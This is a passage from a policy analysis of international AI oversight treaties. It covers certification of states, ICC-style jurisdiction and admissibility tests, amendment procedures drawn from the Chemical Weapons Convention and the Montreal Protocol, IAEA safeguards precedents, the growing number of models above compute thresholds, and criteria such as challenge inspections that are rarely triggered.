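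Such a disagreement might go unnoticed. Because of security clearances, institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from their own countries, and would then have to accept one another's results. An institute that depends on government funding would be judging companies that the same government wants to succeed. The random repeat tests suggested earlier could expose a lenient institute, but only if governments gave outside testers the same access.

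*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify states instead of companies or projects. The organisation would check whether a country's AI rules met international standards and whether its regulator enforced those rules. The national regulator would still decide which developers and training runs to examine. The proposal is modelled on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which checks how well states oversee aviation safety.

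Certified states would ban imports of goods that incorporate AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop exporting specialised chips to them. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start the scheme and that the trade rules would then encourage others to join. Belfield has a similar plan based on chips alone, in which only states with certified rules could import the most advanced chips.

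In a stronger version of the scheme, each state must write the trade bans into its own law before it can get a certificate. The bans would then take effect automatically, and governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing them. This solves a common problem with sanctions, in which each government hopes another will bear the cost.

Certification leaves companies to national law, as most treaties do, and spares the organisation from judging a thousand runs a year. But its main penalty, withdrawing a country's certificate, affects every developer there. If a country supervised 49 developers well but protected the fiftieth, its national champion, the organisation would have to either tolerate this or penalise all 50. It would probably hesitate to withdraw the certificate, especially from the United States or China, because other certified states would lose valuable imports too.

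Certification combined with a right to inspect individual runs looks like the best of these designs for a treaty that has to include both leading powers. National regulators would do most of the work, and the inspections would show whether they were doing it properly.

### A court that rules on its own powers

In all three designs, a government could argue that the treaty does not cover a particular run. The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression under a treaty called the Rome Statute, and it has a procedure for arguments that a case falls outside that treaty.

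Article 19 of the statute requires the Court to satisfy itself that it has jurisdiction in every case, so the judges decide whether a case is within their own powers. Article 17 adds admissibility tests, which determine whether the Court should take a case it has the power to hear.

The main admissibility test is complementarity. The Court leaves a case to a state that is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it, and steps in if the state is unwilling or unable to do so. A state is unwilling if, for example, it holds proceedings to shield the suspect. In 2011 Kenya asked the Court to give up its cases against six prominent Kenyans. The judges refused because Kenya had not shown that it was investigating the same people for substantially the same conduct.

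In 2013, judges at the International Criminal Court let Libya try Abdullah al-Senussi, a former intelligence chief, but not Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, the former leader's son. A militia was holding Gaddafi, and the government had been unable to take custody of him.

An AI treaty could apply the same test to national oversight. The international body would leave a training run to the home state if that state was genuinely examining the same model for the same danger. A general promise to regulate AI would not be enough, nor would a privacy investigation of a model whose hacking ability worried other states. Many governments would accept this more readily than the ECB's approach, under which Landeskreditbank could not avoid ECB supervision by showing that German supervision was sufficient. But the body would have to judge whether each state's examination was genuine, and that could take longer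 than the training run.

The other test that would be useful for AI is gravity, which allows the Court to turn down cases too minor to justify its involvement. In 2014 its prosecutor declined to investigate an Israeli raid on a flotilla bound for Gaza, in which ten people had died. She thought that soldiers had probably committed war crimes, but that the case was not grave enough for the Court. Judges told her to reconsider, but she kept to her decision.

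An AI body could use a gravity test to screen out models that meet the criterion but could do only limited harm. The staff could close the file on such a model without changing the rules. People would disagree about how much harm is enough, as they did in the flotilla case, so the body should have to publish its reasons.

The ICC allows challenges from suspects, states with jurisdiction over the case, and states whose acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction is required. Each can normally challenge only once, before the trial or at its start, and can appeal the ruling. When a state brings a challenge, the prosecutor must suspend the investigation until the judges rule. Existing warrants remain valid, and the judges can let the prosecutor collect evidence that might otherwise disappear.

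Suspending a developer's duties during a challenge would be a mistake in an AI treaty. Kenya's challenge took about five months, including the appeal. If a developer began a 100-day training run on the day its government filed such a challenge, it would have a finished model more than seven weeks before the final ruling. The EU's rule is safer because the provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments.

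The ICC's final say also has practical limits. The United States, China and Russia have not joined, and the Court has no police force. In September 2024 Mongolia, a member, received Vladimir Putin without arresting him, despite the Court's warrant. Judges can settle whether a treaty covers a model, but other states would have to make a powerful government comply.

### When states keep the decision

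Some states accept a court's authority but reserve the right to decide which disputes it can hear. France once accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice except over matters that the French government itself considered domestic. When France sued Norway over unpaid loans, Norway was entitled to rely on the same exception and said that the loans were a domestic matter. The Court ruled in 1957 that it therefore had no jurisdiction over the case.

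A similar clause in an AI treaty might cover "frontier models, as determined by the state concerned". It would make the treaty much easier to sign, but any government could exempt an awkward model from oversight by saying it was not at the frontier. France's experience suggests that even the state that asks for such a clause may regret it.

States can also keep control through voting rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues both provide for challenge inspections, but with opposite defaults. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council (31 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the requesting state nor the state facing inspection takes part in the vote. Under the MIRI draft, an inspection needs the consent of every council member, so any one member can block it.

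Under the MIRI draft, once the council agrees to an inspection, the state has to open the site within 24 hours, and officials from another member can search people and vehicles that leave in the meantime. But each state can face at most 20 such inspections a year, and both it and the state that asked for the inspection must approve the inspectors. A state could delay an inspection by repeatedly rejecting inspectors, unless both sides had approved a list in advance, as the draft encourages.

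An AI treaty could divide coverage disputes by subject. Technical experts could decide whether a training run exceeded a compute threshold, since they can calculate that from records. Judges could decide whether the treaty covers a research model that nobody plans to sell. A council of states could then choose the penalty. This would prevent governments from using a political vote to change a measurement, although they could still disagree about whether a dispute was technical, legal or political.

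### Military systems

Many AI rules leave out military systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found exemptions for defence or national security across its sample, most clearly in the EU's AI Act. Governments often regulate military AI through unpublished documents, so outsiders cannot tell whether a country has secret rules or none.

International proposals differ on whether to exempt military and intelligence systems. Trager and colleagues exclude systems that states build for these purposes, because they expect those systems to need different rules. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would ideally cover public and private models for civilian or military use. Scher and colleagues include military sites but allow less intrusive inspection methods there, such as more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors.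 They admit that other states may consider this unfair.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states will be involved in the major AI projects of the future, and that well-resourced states will therefore pose the main threat to an agreement. If so, a treaty limited to civilian AI would miss the projects that rival governments fear most. On the assumptions used earlier, a military data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. An exemption for military sites would leave that capacity unchecked.

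An exemption for military systems also needs a test of what counts as military. A company might train a general-purpose model under a defence contract, give one copy to the army and sell access to another. A test based on the contract would let governments exempt a commercial model by funding part of it. A test based on use would exempt the army's copy but cover the commercial one, even though they are the same model.

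A better compromise would be to cover all large training runs but let states withhold some information about them. The state would declare a military run's compute and location, and inspectors would confirm the number of chips and the total operations without learning what the model was for. Other governments would know that the run existed and how large it was, but not what the model could do, so this compromise works for a compute threshold but not for a capability threshold. Some governments would reject even this disclosure, because a data centre's location can make it a target.

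### Confidential evidence

Inspectors need evidence that developers and governments want to keep secret. A model's parameters can be worth billions of dollars and fit on portable storage devices, while its training data may contain medical records or classified documents. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors can't take data or storage devices away, the technical body records who has looked at sensitive data, and member states get no access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees.

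The same draft gives the United States and China all the information the technical body receives. A French or South Korean developer would have to assume that its training code could reach the governments of its main competitors. The two powers might insist on this access, but it gives every other member a reason to declare as little as possible.

Some checks need very little secret information. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run may fail to answer in time. The auditor finds out whether the chip is in use but learns nothing about the work. This can help confirm compute totals, but testing for dangerous abilities still requires access to the model.

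Accusations can depend on secrets too. A government whose spies find an undeclared run may want the body to act, but not want to reveal how it knows. The ICC faced this problem in its first trial, of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga. Its prosecutor had obtained more than 200 documents, mostly from the UN, on condition that they stayed confidential. Some might have helped the defence, but he could not show them to the defence or even to the judges. The judges halted the case in June 2008 and let it resume that November only after they gained access to the documents.

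An AI body should follow the same principle, so that whoever decides a case sees all the evidence for it. Otherwise, a government could stop a rival's project by making an accusation that nobody could check. The body could use secret intelligence to choose where to inspect, then base its decision on what the inspectors found. If a state refused the inspection, the body could count the refusal against it.

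### Developers without a hearing

A developer could lose a year's work because of the body's decision and have no right to contest it. Most treaties allow only states to bring cases. The MIRI draft follows this pattern. Only a member state can raise a concern, which the Executive Council then handles, and companies have no appeal. The draft does protect employees who report violations and gives them a confidential channel.

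The company would have to persuade its home government to argue on its behalf. The government might refuse because it wanted a favour from the other states, or because it disliked the company. It might also defend a dangerous project too eagerly. Either way, the body would hear the government's account of a model that the company's engineers understood much better.

The law of the sea offers a useful exception. The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, and companies with contracts can take certain disputes with it to a special chamber of judges. The chamber can decide whether the Authority has broken a contract or exceeded its powers, but it cannot replace the Authority's discretion with its own. An AI treaty could give developers a similar right to challenge how their compute was calculated, how a test was conducted or whether the procedure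 was followed, without letting judges decide how much risk the world should accept.

Certification would be a simpler way to give developers a hearing. The national regulator would decide on each training run, so a company could challenge the decision in the national courts, wherever those courts were independent. Other states would have no part in the case, so if a court exempted a dangerous model, they could only object to how the country regulated AI and threaten to withdraw its certificate.

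## How the scope of oversight grows beyond its original purpose

The number of systems a criterion covers can grow after members agree on it. More systems may exceed a fixed threshold, members may add to a list, officials may interpret an open-ended term more broadly, or members may give the oversight body new tasks. This growth is scope creep only if it goes beyond what members agreed to, and they often disagree about whether it does.

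### More models above the same limit

A law that set its limit at 10²³ FLOP of training compute in 2017 would have gone from covering two AI systems to covering hundreds by 2025, without any change to its text. The first two systems above that level appeared in 2017, and both were versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) counted 81 such systems, most of them language models. By May 2025 there were probably at least 324, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

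The number of models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP grew in the same way, starting later. Kumar and Manning report that four models had passed it by 2023 and 24 by the end of 2024. Epoch AI later listed 33, plus 22 that might have passed it but probably had not. Only two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and the figure for Opus 4 is speculative. The table adds the median forecasts from both groups.

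| Threshold | Date | Models above it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2023 | 4 | Kumar and Manning, count |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | End of 2024 | 24 | Kumar and Manning, count |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Mid-2025 | 33 | Epoch AI, count |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | End of 2026 | 77 | Kumar and Manning, forecast |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | End of 2028 | 165 | Kumar and Manning, forecast |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Mid-2025 | 2 | Epoch AI, count |
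| 10²⁶ FLOP | End of 2026 | 24 | Kumar and Manning, forecast |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Start of 2027 | About 30 | Epoch AI, forecast |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | End of 2028 | 81 | Kumar and Manning, forecast |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2030 | 235 | Epoch AI, forecast |

The number of models covered multiplies because training runs grow much faster than laws change. The compute used to train frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a limit set at the size of the world's largest training run would equal a fifth of the largest run a year later and a tenth after about 17 months. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year to fall within a factor of ten of the largest run, so a limit that first covered one model would soon cover many. Models that pass a fixed limit also stay above it, so the total rises even in years with few new models.

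These forecasts date from the spring of 2025 and may prove too high. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* described reports that companies no longer saw enough benefit from ever larger pre-training runs. The newest models on Epoch AI's list date from mid-2025, so the list can't be used to check the forecast of 77 for the end of 2026. But the supply of chips is still growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that new computing capacity was doubling every nine months. Even in Epoch AI's scenario where investment levels off after disappointing progress, there are 61 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, compared with 528 in its most expansive scenario.

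Outsiders cannot always tell which models exceed a compute threshold. Many developers do not publish their training compute, so Epoch AI estimates some of it from test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. For Qwen-2.5 72B, which was trained with 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, this method gives 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would wrongly put it above the EU's threshold. The number of models covered also depends on what counts as a separate model. DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further, and Epoch AI counts the two as one model, but a treaty that counted every retrained version separately would cover many more models.

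Whether this growth is scope creep depends on the purpose of the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028 could match one that would have needed about 240 times as much in 2023. A body meant to oversee every model above a certain level of danger would have good reason to examine all 165 models, while one meant to oversee the most advanced models would spend most of its time on models far behind them. A treaty that states only the compute limit doesn't settle which purpose applies. With 165 models to check instead of 33, the body has to find five times as many inspectors or check each model less thoroughly.

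### Changing the list

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can change its schedules much more easily than its main text. An amendment to the main text fails if a single member votes against it at the amendment conference, and every state that votes in favour must then ratify it. The OPCW's Executive Council makes a recommendation on a proposed change to the schedules, or to technical points in the annexes, within 90 days of receiving it. If the Council recommends the change and no member objects within another 90 days, the change binds every member 180 days later. If a member objects, the proposal goes to the conference of all members, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. A state that loses the vote cannot opt out of the change, though it can leave the convention.

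Members first used this procedure to add chemicals after an attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a group of Soviet-developed nerve agents that the schedules did not list. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents in October 2018, and Russia submitted its own proposal. The conference adopted the joint proposal and a revised version of the Russian one by consensus in November 2019. The changes took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

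The general chemical formula for each of the two families fits a very large number of compounds, so a short amendment greatly increased the number of compounds covered. Few people regarded this as scope creep. The convention already banned the use of these compounds as weapons, and no major industry depended on them. An AI body that added a class of models to its list would probably be adding products that companies were already selling.

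The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has different rules for tightening limits and for adding substances to the list it controls. Members can adjust the amounts and dates for substances already on the list. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. An adjustment binds all members, including those that voted against it, about six months after the formal notice.

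The Montreal Protocol originally required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992, which no government had to ratify, turned this into a phase-out by 1996. But to control HFCs, which had replaced the older gases and warm the climate, members had to negotiate an amendment. They adopted it in Kigali in 2016, and it binds only the states that ratify it. The United States ratified it in 2022.

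The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI allows its scope to change quickly. If inaction would pose a security risk, the director-general of its technical body can immediately change the compute limits, the size at which a chip cluster is covered and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and any council member can veto it.

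Suppose a Brazilian laboratory has approval for a run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP. On 1 March the director-general lowers the prohibition limit from 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²³, and the laboratory has to stop. If the council still consists of the United States and China, both have to approve the new limit for it to last beyond 31 March, and Brazil has no vote at any stage.

| Procedure | What it can change | Whose agreement it needs | Who is bound |
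|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical schedules | Listed chemicals | No objection from any member, or a two-thirds vote | All members |
| Montreal adjustment | Amounts and dates for listed substances | Two-thirds, with majorities in both groups of countries | All members |
| Montreal amendment | New substances | Two-thirds, followed by ratification | States that ratify |
| MIRI draft, first thirty days | Compute limits, cluster size, research boundaries | The director-general, unless a council member vetoes | All members |
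| MIRI draft, after thirty days | The same | Every council member | All members |

The MIRI procedure needs to be fast because a cluster of 1,000 H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, so a change that took a year, as in the chemical convention, would come far too late. But under the emergency power, a director-general can tighten a limit in a day by citing a security risk, while relaxing it normally takes the consent of every council member. The draft also applies the same procedure to research boundaries as to compute limits. Lowering a compute limit resembles a Montreal adjustment, because states have already accepted that kind of control, but restricting a new field of research is closer to adding HFCs, which required each state's consent.

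### Wider readings of the same words

The scope of nuclear safeguards grew after the 1991 Gulf War without a treaty amendment. Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. Inspectors then discovered that it had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at Tuwaitha, where the IAEA had regularly checked declared material.

Iraq's safeguards agreement, like those of other states without nuclear weapons, already applied to "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities, but inspectors had concentrated on what states declared. In 1992 the IAEA's Board affirmed that the agency could also look for material that states had not declared. This reading was broader than the one the agency had followed for two decades, but it fitted the agreement's wording well and served the original purpose, since a state that hides its material is the most likely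 to be making a weapon.

The agency's officials then checked whether the existing agreements allowed each new measure they wanted. Inspectors could already enter certain buildings, so they could take swabs there and test them for traces of uranium without further consent. They needed new consent to visit workshops that made centrifuge parts or to demand information about research that used no nuclear material. In May 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a model text for these powers, and left each state to decide whether to accept it. More than 140 states have done so. Brazil has long refused, and Iran applied its protocol voluntarily until February 2021.

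The state-level concept caused more trouble because nobody asked states to accept it separately. Under the older method, the type of plant and the amount of material largely determined how much inspection a site received. Under the state-level concept, the agency looks at the country as a whole, works out how it could acquire material for a weapon, and plans inspections around those possibilities. It can draw on satellite images, public sources and information from other governments. Two countries with identical reactors may therefore receive different amounts of inspection.

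Russia and several other countries objected in 2012 and 2013 that the Board had never approved the concept, that the concept made inspections depend on officials' opinions of a country, and that rival governments could influence those opinions with selective intelligence. The IAEA answered that it was only using its existing rights more efficiently, and that it could reduce routine inspections in countries where it had found no sign of hidden activity. In 2014 its director-general gave the Board a long document explaining the concept and assured members that it created no new rights or obligations. The Board took note of the document but did not formally approve the concept, which the agency continued to use.

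Both sides had a point. The concept gave inspectors no new access, so strictly speaking the scope of oversight stayed the same. But a government that had calculated its maximum inspection effort before signing, as the model agreement allowed, could no longer predict how much of that maximum it would face. An AI oversight body could cause the same dispute without changing its compute threshold, for example by testing one country's models every month and another's every two years.

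### New tasks for an existing body

In April 1991, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, in which it directed the IAEA to inspect Iraq's nuclear capabilities and remove or destroy anything that could serve a weapons programme. This was a new task for the inspectors who uncovered Iraq's programme, because ordinary safeguards include no power to dismantle anything. The Council imposed these measures without Iraq's consent, which it could not do to a member with a veto.

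Members can also give a body a new task by majority vote. The OPCW's inspectors used to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. In June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Russia, which voted against, argued that this went beyond the convention and intruded on the Security Council's role. Supporters replied that the convention bans the use of chemical weapons and that members are responsible for making sure states comply with it. The supporters' reading is plausible, but the vote turned a technical inspectorate into one that accuses governments, and some members had clearly not expected that when they joined.

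By contrast, the International Court of Justice refused to answer when the World Health Organization asked it in 1993 whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful. The Court decided this by 11 votes to three in July 1996. It reasoned that nuclear weapons have the same effects on health whether an attack is lawful or not, so the organisation did not need a ruling on legality to do its work. The UN system had also made other bodies responsible for arms control and the use of force.

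A majority of the World Health Organization's members voted to ask the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful. The Court held that this vote, which some members had opposed, did not by itself show that the members had agreed to read the organisation's constitution so broadly. On the same day, the Court did answer a similar question from the UN General Assembly, whose remit is much wider. By the same reasoning, a body created to prevent loss of control over AI could investigate how a model escaped from a test, but it could not decide whether a war fought with AI was lawful.

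### A definition that could include spellcheck

Scher and colleagues define AI as any computer system whose tasks involve thinking, planning or learning, or that acts in the physical, social or digital world. Read literally, this might include a thermostat. They concede that the definition may be too broad, and say it should not apply to obviously safe systems such as spellcheck or image recognition. They adapted it from an American whistleblower protection bill. A broad definition does little harm there because it only protects more people, but in a treaty that restricts research it exposes more people to restrictions.

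The draft defines AI broadly because a treaty that covered only machine learning would encourage researchers to find another route to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task. Numerical limits narrow the effect of this definition on training and hardware, since ordinary software such as a spellchecker doesn't need 10²² FLOP. The broad definition matters more for rules without numerical limits. The draft defines "dangerous AI activities" as anything that substantially increases the risk of superintelligence, including early steps towards it, and lets the technical body elaborate the list over time. It also presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. This presumption would apply to a company that miscounted and used 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

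The IAEA's model agreement also begins with a broad term, but it specifies the exemptions and the point at which safeguards start, with quantities. In the MIRI draft, the technical body decides later which safe uses to exempt, and any council member can veto its decision. A hospital therefore can't rely on such an exemption the way a mining company can rely on the one for uranium ore.

A court would also find it hard to apply the reasoning of the World Health Organization case to the MIRI draft. The court could stop the technical body from using chip inspections to enforce copyright, because that has nothing to do with superintelligence. But the draft bans activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence and says that nobody knows how far away it is, so the body could justify restricting almost any research that makes AI more efficient.

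The research restrictions may grow. Scher and colleagues want them to be as narrow as possible, but say they may eventually have to include other approaches to AI if those seem likely to lead to superintelligence. Training runs above 10²² FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, so every new method is prohibited for these runs until the technical body approves it. The draft therefore prohibits more with each invention, without anyone having to vote for the increase. By contrast, a new chemical is free of routine declarations until members add it to a schedule.

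Suppose a medical researcher finds a better way to train a model that spots tumours, and needs 2 × 10²² FLOP to test it. This would take 16 H100s about five weeks at 40% utilisation. She would have to declare the run, hand over her code and data, wait for the technical body to approve her method, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors. Her model poses no danger of superintelligence, but the method might also improve a general-purpose model, so the inspectors could have a legitimate reason to hesitate.

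Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they defend it partly as a way to limit the growth of hardware monitoring. If a given ability needs only a third as much compute each year, the oversight body has to monitor ever smaller clusters to get the same assurance. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues call morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. By their reasoning, controlling the work of the thousands or tens of thousands of people who can advance the field is less intrusive than monitoring everyone's hardware.

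That argument holds if the restrictions stop progress in methods. If research continues in secret or outside the treaty, both kinds of oversight will grow. A scope that cannot grow is also dangerous. If the IAEA had kept checking only declared material, a state could have repeated what Iraq did, and a treaty tied to today's training methods could miss a dangerous system built in another way. But the objection about consent remains, because a government that accepted limits on large training runs has not agreed to let foreign inspectors question its mathematicians. If the oversight body can extend its reach that far without asking, cautious governments may refuse to join or may leave later, and inspectors would then have no access to their training runs either.

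### Keeping growth within limits

An expiry date protects consent because opponents don't have to win a vote to end a measure. Under the MIRI draft, a disputed emergency change expires after thirty days. But that provision does not say whether the director-general may then reissue the same change, so a treaty that used this safeguard would have to forbid renewal without new evidence. An expiry date for a whole treaty is riskier. The NPT originally had a term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. If they had failed to agree, the main legal barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons might have lapsed.

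A duty to raise outdated limits would address the growing number of models above a fixed threshold. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will either have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. But the treaty has to define "outdated", because the correct update depends on the threshold's purpose. Suppose the threshold starts at 10²⁵ FLOP. If it is meant to keep pace with the largest training runs, and these grow fivefold a year, it would have to rise to about 1.3 × 10²⁷ in three years. If it is meant to keep covering the same level of ability, and methods improve threefold a year, it would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²³ over the same period. The two results differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

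A simple duty to raise the threshold would favour developers, while a simple duty to lower it would favour expanding oversight. A required yearly review would be better, with published figures for how many models were covered and how many of those turned out to be dangerous. If 160 of 165 models pass every test, the members have a strong case for raising the threshold. The EU's experience suggests that the duty also needs a deadline, because the Commission decides for itself when the EU's threshold needs updating.

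Opt-outs preserve consent most completely, but they have a serious weakness: a state with something to hide can stay out, as it can with the Additional Protocol, which more than 140 states have accepted. This weakness would be worse for AI because so few countries have frontier developers. If 60 states accepted a new limit and the United States opted out, the change might not affect most of the relevant models. Opt-outs make more sense for duties that are useful even if some states don't take part, such as sharing incident reports.

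A supermajority rule lets a treaty adapt without giving each state a veto, and the Montreal Protocol's double majority also stops one group of countries from imposing costs on another. An AI treaty could require two-thirds of all members and a majority of those with frontier developers. If five of 100 members had such developers, a change would need 67 votes, including at least three of the five. It could pass even if the United States and China both voted against it. That would be fair to the other 98 members, but neither country seems likely to sign on those terms. The treaty could make the rule easier to accept by limiting each change, for example to a factor of three in any year, and by requiring ratification before the body could enter a new field.

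Judicial review works best when a body has clearly gone outside its field, as the World Health Organization had. It is also slow, and the International Court of Justice took almost three years to reply in that case. States cannot sue an international organisation at the Court, and only authorised bodies can ask it for an advisory opinion. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the request has to come from the conference of members or the Executive Council, with the UN General Assembly's authorisation, so the 24 states that opposed the OPCW's new task in 2018 could not have gone to the Court on their own. An AI treaty could let a quarter of its members refer such a question to judges and require a ruling within 60 days. Until the judges ruled, existing oversight would continue, but the body could not begin the disputed task.

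## Why some criteria never trigger

When an oversight body gets no reports for a year, outsiders cannot tell whether there was nothing to worry about or a problem went unreported. A problem may go unreported because the limit is too high, the evidence is missing, the text does not define what counts, or every government that could raise the alarm prefers not to.

Suppose a treaty requires a report on any model that can shut down a hospital network without human help, and no report arrives. If independent testers gave every new model many attempts and none succeeded, that is good news. If nobody ran the tests, the lack of reports is no evidence either way. (Inconclusive tests fall in between, which is why a treaty might presume coverage until the developer resolves the doubt.)

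A body can look for such flaws by applying its criterion to past events. For example, testing a criterion tied to a product's release against the 2026 incidents would have exposed its weakness. The body can do this without new powers if it has a list of past cases that its members agree it should have heard about.

### Limits that efficiency outruns

A compute limit can work at first and stop working later. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today and the limit is 10²⁵. The first developer to train such a model exceeds the limit by a factor of ten, so the body finds out. If better methods then divide the compute needed by r each year, the requirement falls to the limit after:

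Years = log 10 ÷ log r

Suppose developers must report models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year. A model that takes ten times the threshold to train today would fall below it in about 2.1 years. After that, another developer can train a model with the same ability and have nothing to report.

Estimates of r differ widely. The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Its range of five to 14 months would put the crossing between 1.4 and 3.9 years away. Epoch AI's later comparison of models on a single scale of test results suggests that r is about 6.

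The highest figures come from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025) by Aaron Scher, who was lead author on the MIRI draft treaty. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how much less compute a later model needed to match an earlier one. His median estimate was that the compute needed fell about 16-fold each year, and an average using his own weights gave about 60-fold. He called this a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes. His method also counts gains from copying stronger models, so it is a poor measure of pure research progress. Those gains are still relevant here, because a developer can stay under a compute limit by copying an ability as well as by rediscovering it.

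The next table also shows what would happen if the treaty lowered its limit to a third each year.

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Time until a fixed limit misses the ability | Time if the limit falls to a third each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | Never |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 16 | 0.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 0.8 years |

The falling limit keeps pace only if the lowest estimate is right. At 16 times a year it adds about seven months, and at 60 times little more than two. These studies used general tests and did not measure a dangerous ability such as designing a weapon. Small models may do better on general tests than at hard practical work, so the true figure for a particular danger could be well below 16. A treaty can allow its limits to be changed quickly, but somebody still has to notice that a smaller model has caught up. That requires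 testing models below the limit, and a body that relies on the limit alone has no reason to do so.

### The American rule at 10²⁶

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the Department of Commerce about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to report planned and current training, the results of safety tests, and how they protected the model against theft. The threshold was about five times the compute that outsiders estimated for GPT-4, the leading model at the time, so the requirement applied only to larger, future models.

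No public record shows that a company reported a general-purpose model under this limit before President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The reports were confidential, so one may exist. The earliest model known to have passed 10²⁶ operations is xAI's Grok-3, released four weeks after the repeal. xAI did much of the training while the order was in force, so it probably owed the government a report, but neither side has said whether xAI filed one.

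The department did start using the order. In January 2024 the White House said it was compelling developers to supply information under the Defense Production Act. In September the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, which it expected to affect no more than 15 companies, including owners of large computing clusters. It had not finished the rule when the order ended.

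For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as proteins, the order set a separate limit of 10²³ operations. ESM3, a protein model from the American company EvolutionaryScale, used about ten times that amount in 2024. The lower limit thus applied to a model within eight months, while the general one may have applied to none in almost 15 months. A fair defence of the general limit is that it was meant for the next generation of models, which arrived in early 2025. But the lack of reports in 2024 was no reason for reassurance about GPT-4 and its rivals, because it showed only that no company had yet built a model that large, not what existing models could do.

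### Inspections that nobody requests

Limits on compute fail for technical reasons, but some other criteria fail even when the law is clear and suspicions are public. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection of another, although only a large majority of the Executive Council could block one. But inspectors visit hundreds of sites a year under the convention's rules for listed chemicals, which don't require any government to accuse another.

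A lack of suspicion is unlikely to explain this. The United States has for years accused Russia of keeping an undeclared chemical weapons programme. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a Novichok nerve agent in 2020, 45 member states put formal questions to Russia under the same article of the convention that allows challenge inspections. Russia answered with questions, and the 45 states went no further.

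A government that requests an inspection takes several risks. It may have to reveal how it got its information. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused state has moved the material, that state can claim to be innocent. The accused state may also demand an inspection in return. The council can make the requesting state pay for the inspection if it decides the request was abusive. The mere possibility of a challenge may deter cheating, as supporters of the procedure argue, but it probably deters much less after decades of open accusations in which nobody has used the procedure.

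The IAEA's equivalent is the special inspection. Under the model safeguards agreement, the agency can ask for access beyond routine inspections if it finds its information insufficient to do its job. The agency's staff start the process, so no government has to accuse another. Even so, it has used the power only twice. One was in 1992, when Romania's new government invited inspectors to look at undeclared work from the Ceaușescu era, including the separation of a tiny amount of plutonium.

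The other case was North Korea, where routine samples did not match what the government had declared. In February 1993 the agency asked to visit two sites at Yongbyon that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced it would leave the NPT. The agency's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April, but the inspectors did not get into the two sites.

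The criterion did work in North Korea, to the extent that the agency found a discrepancy and reported it. The aftermath may have made later directors-general more cautious. After Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in 2007, the agency spent years asking for fuller access but never formally demanded a special inspection, the procedure meant for such cases. In 2011 it concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor, and the Board found Syria in breach of its obligations.

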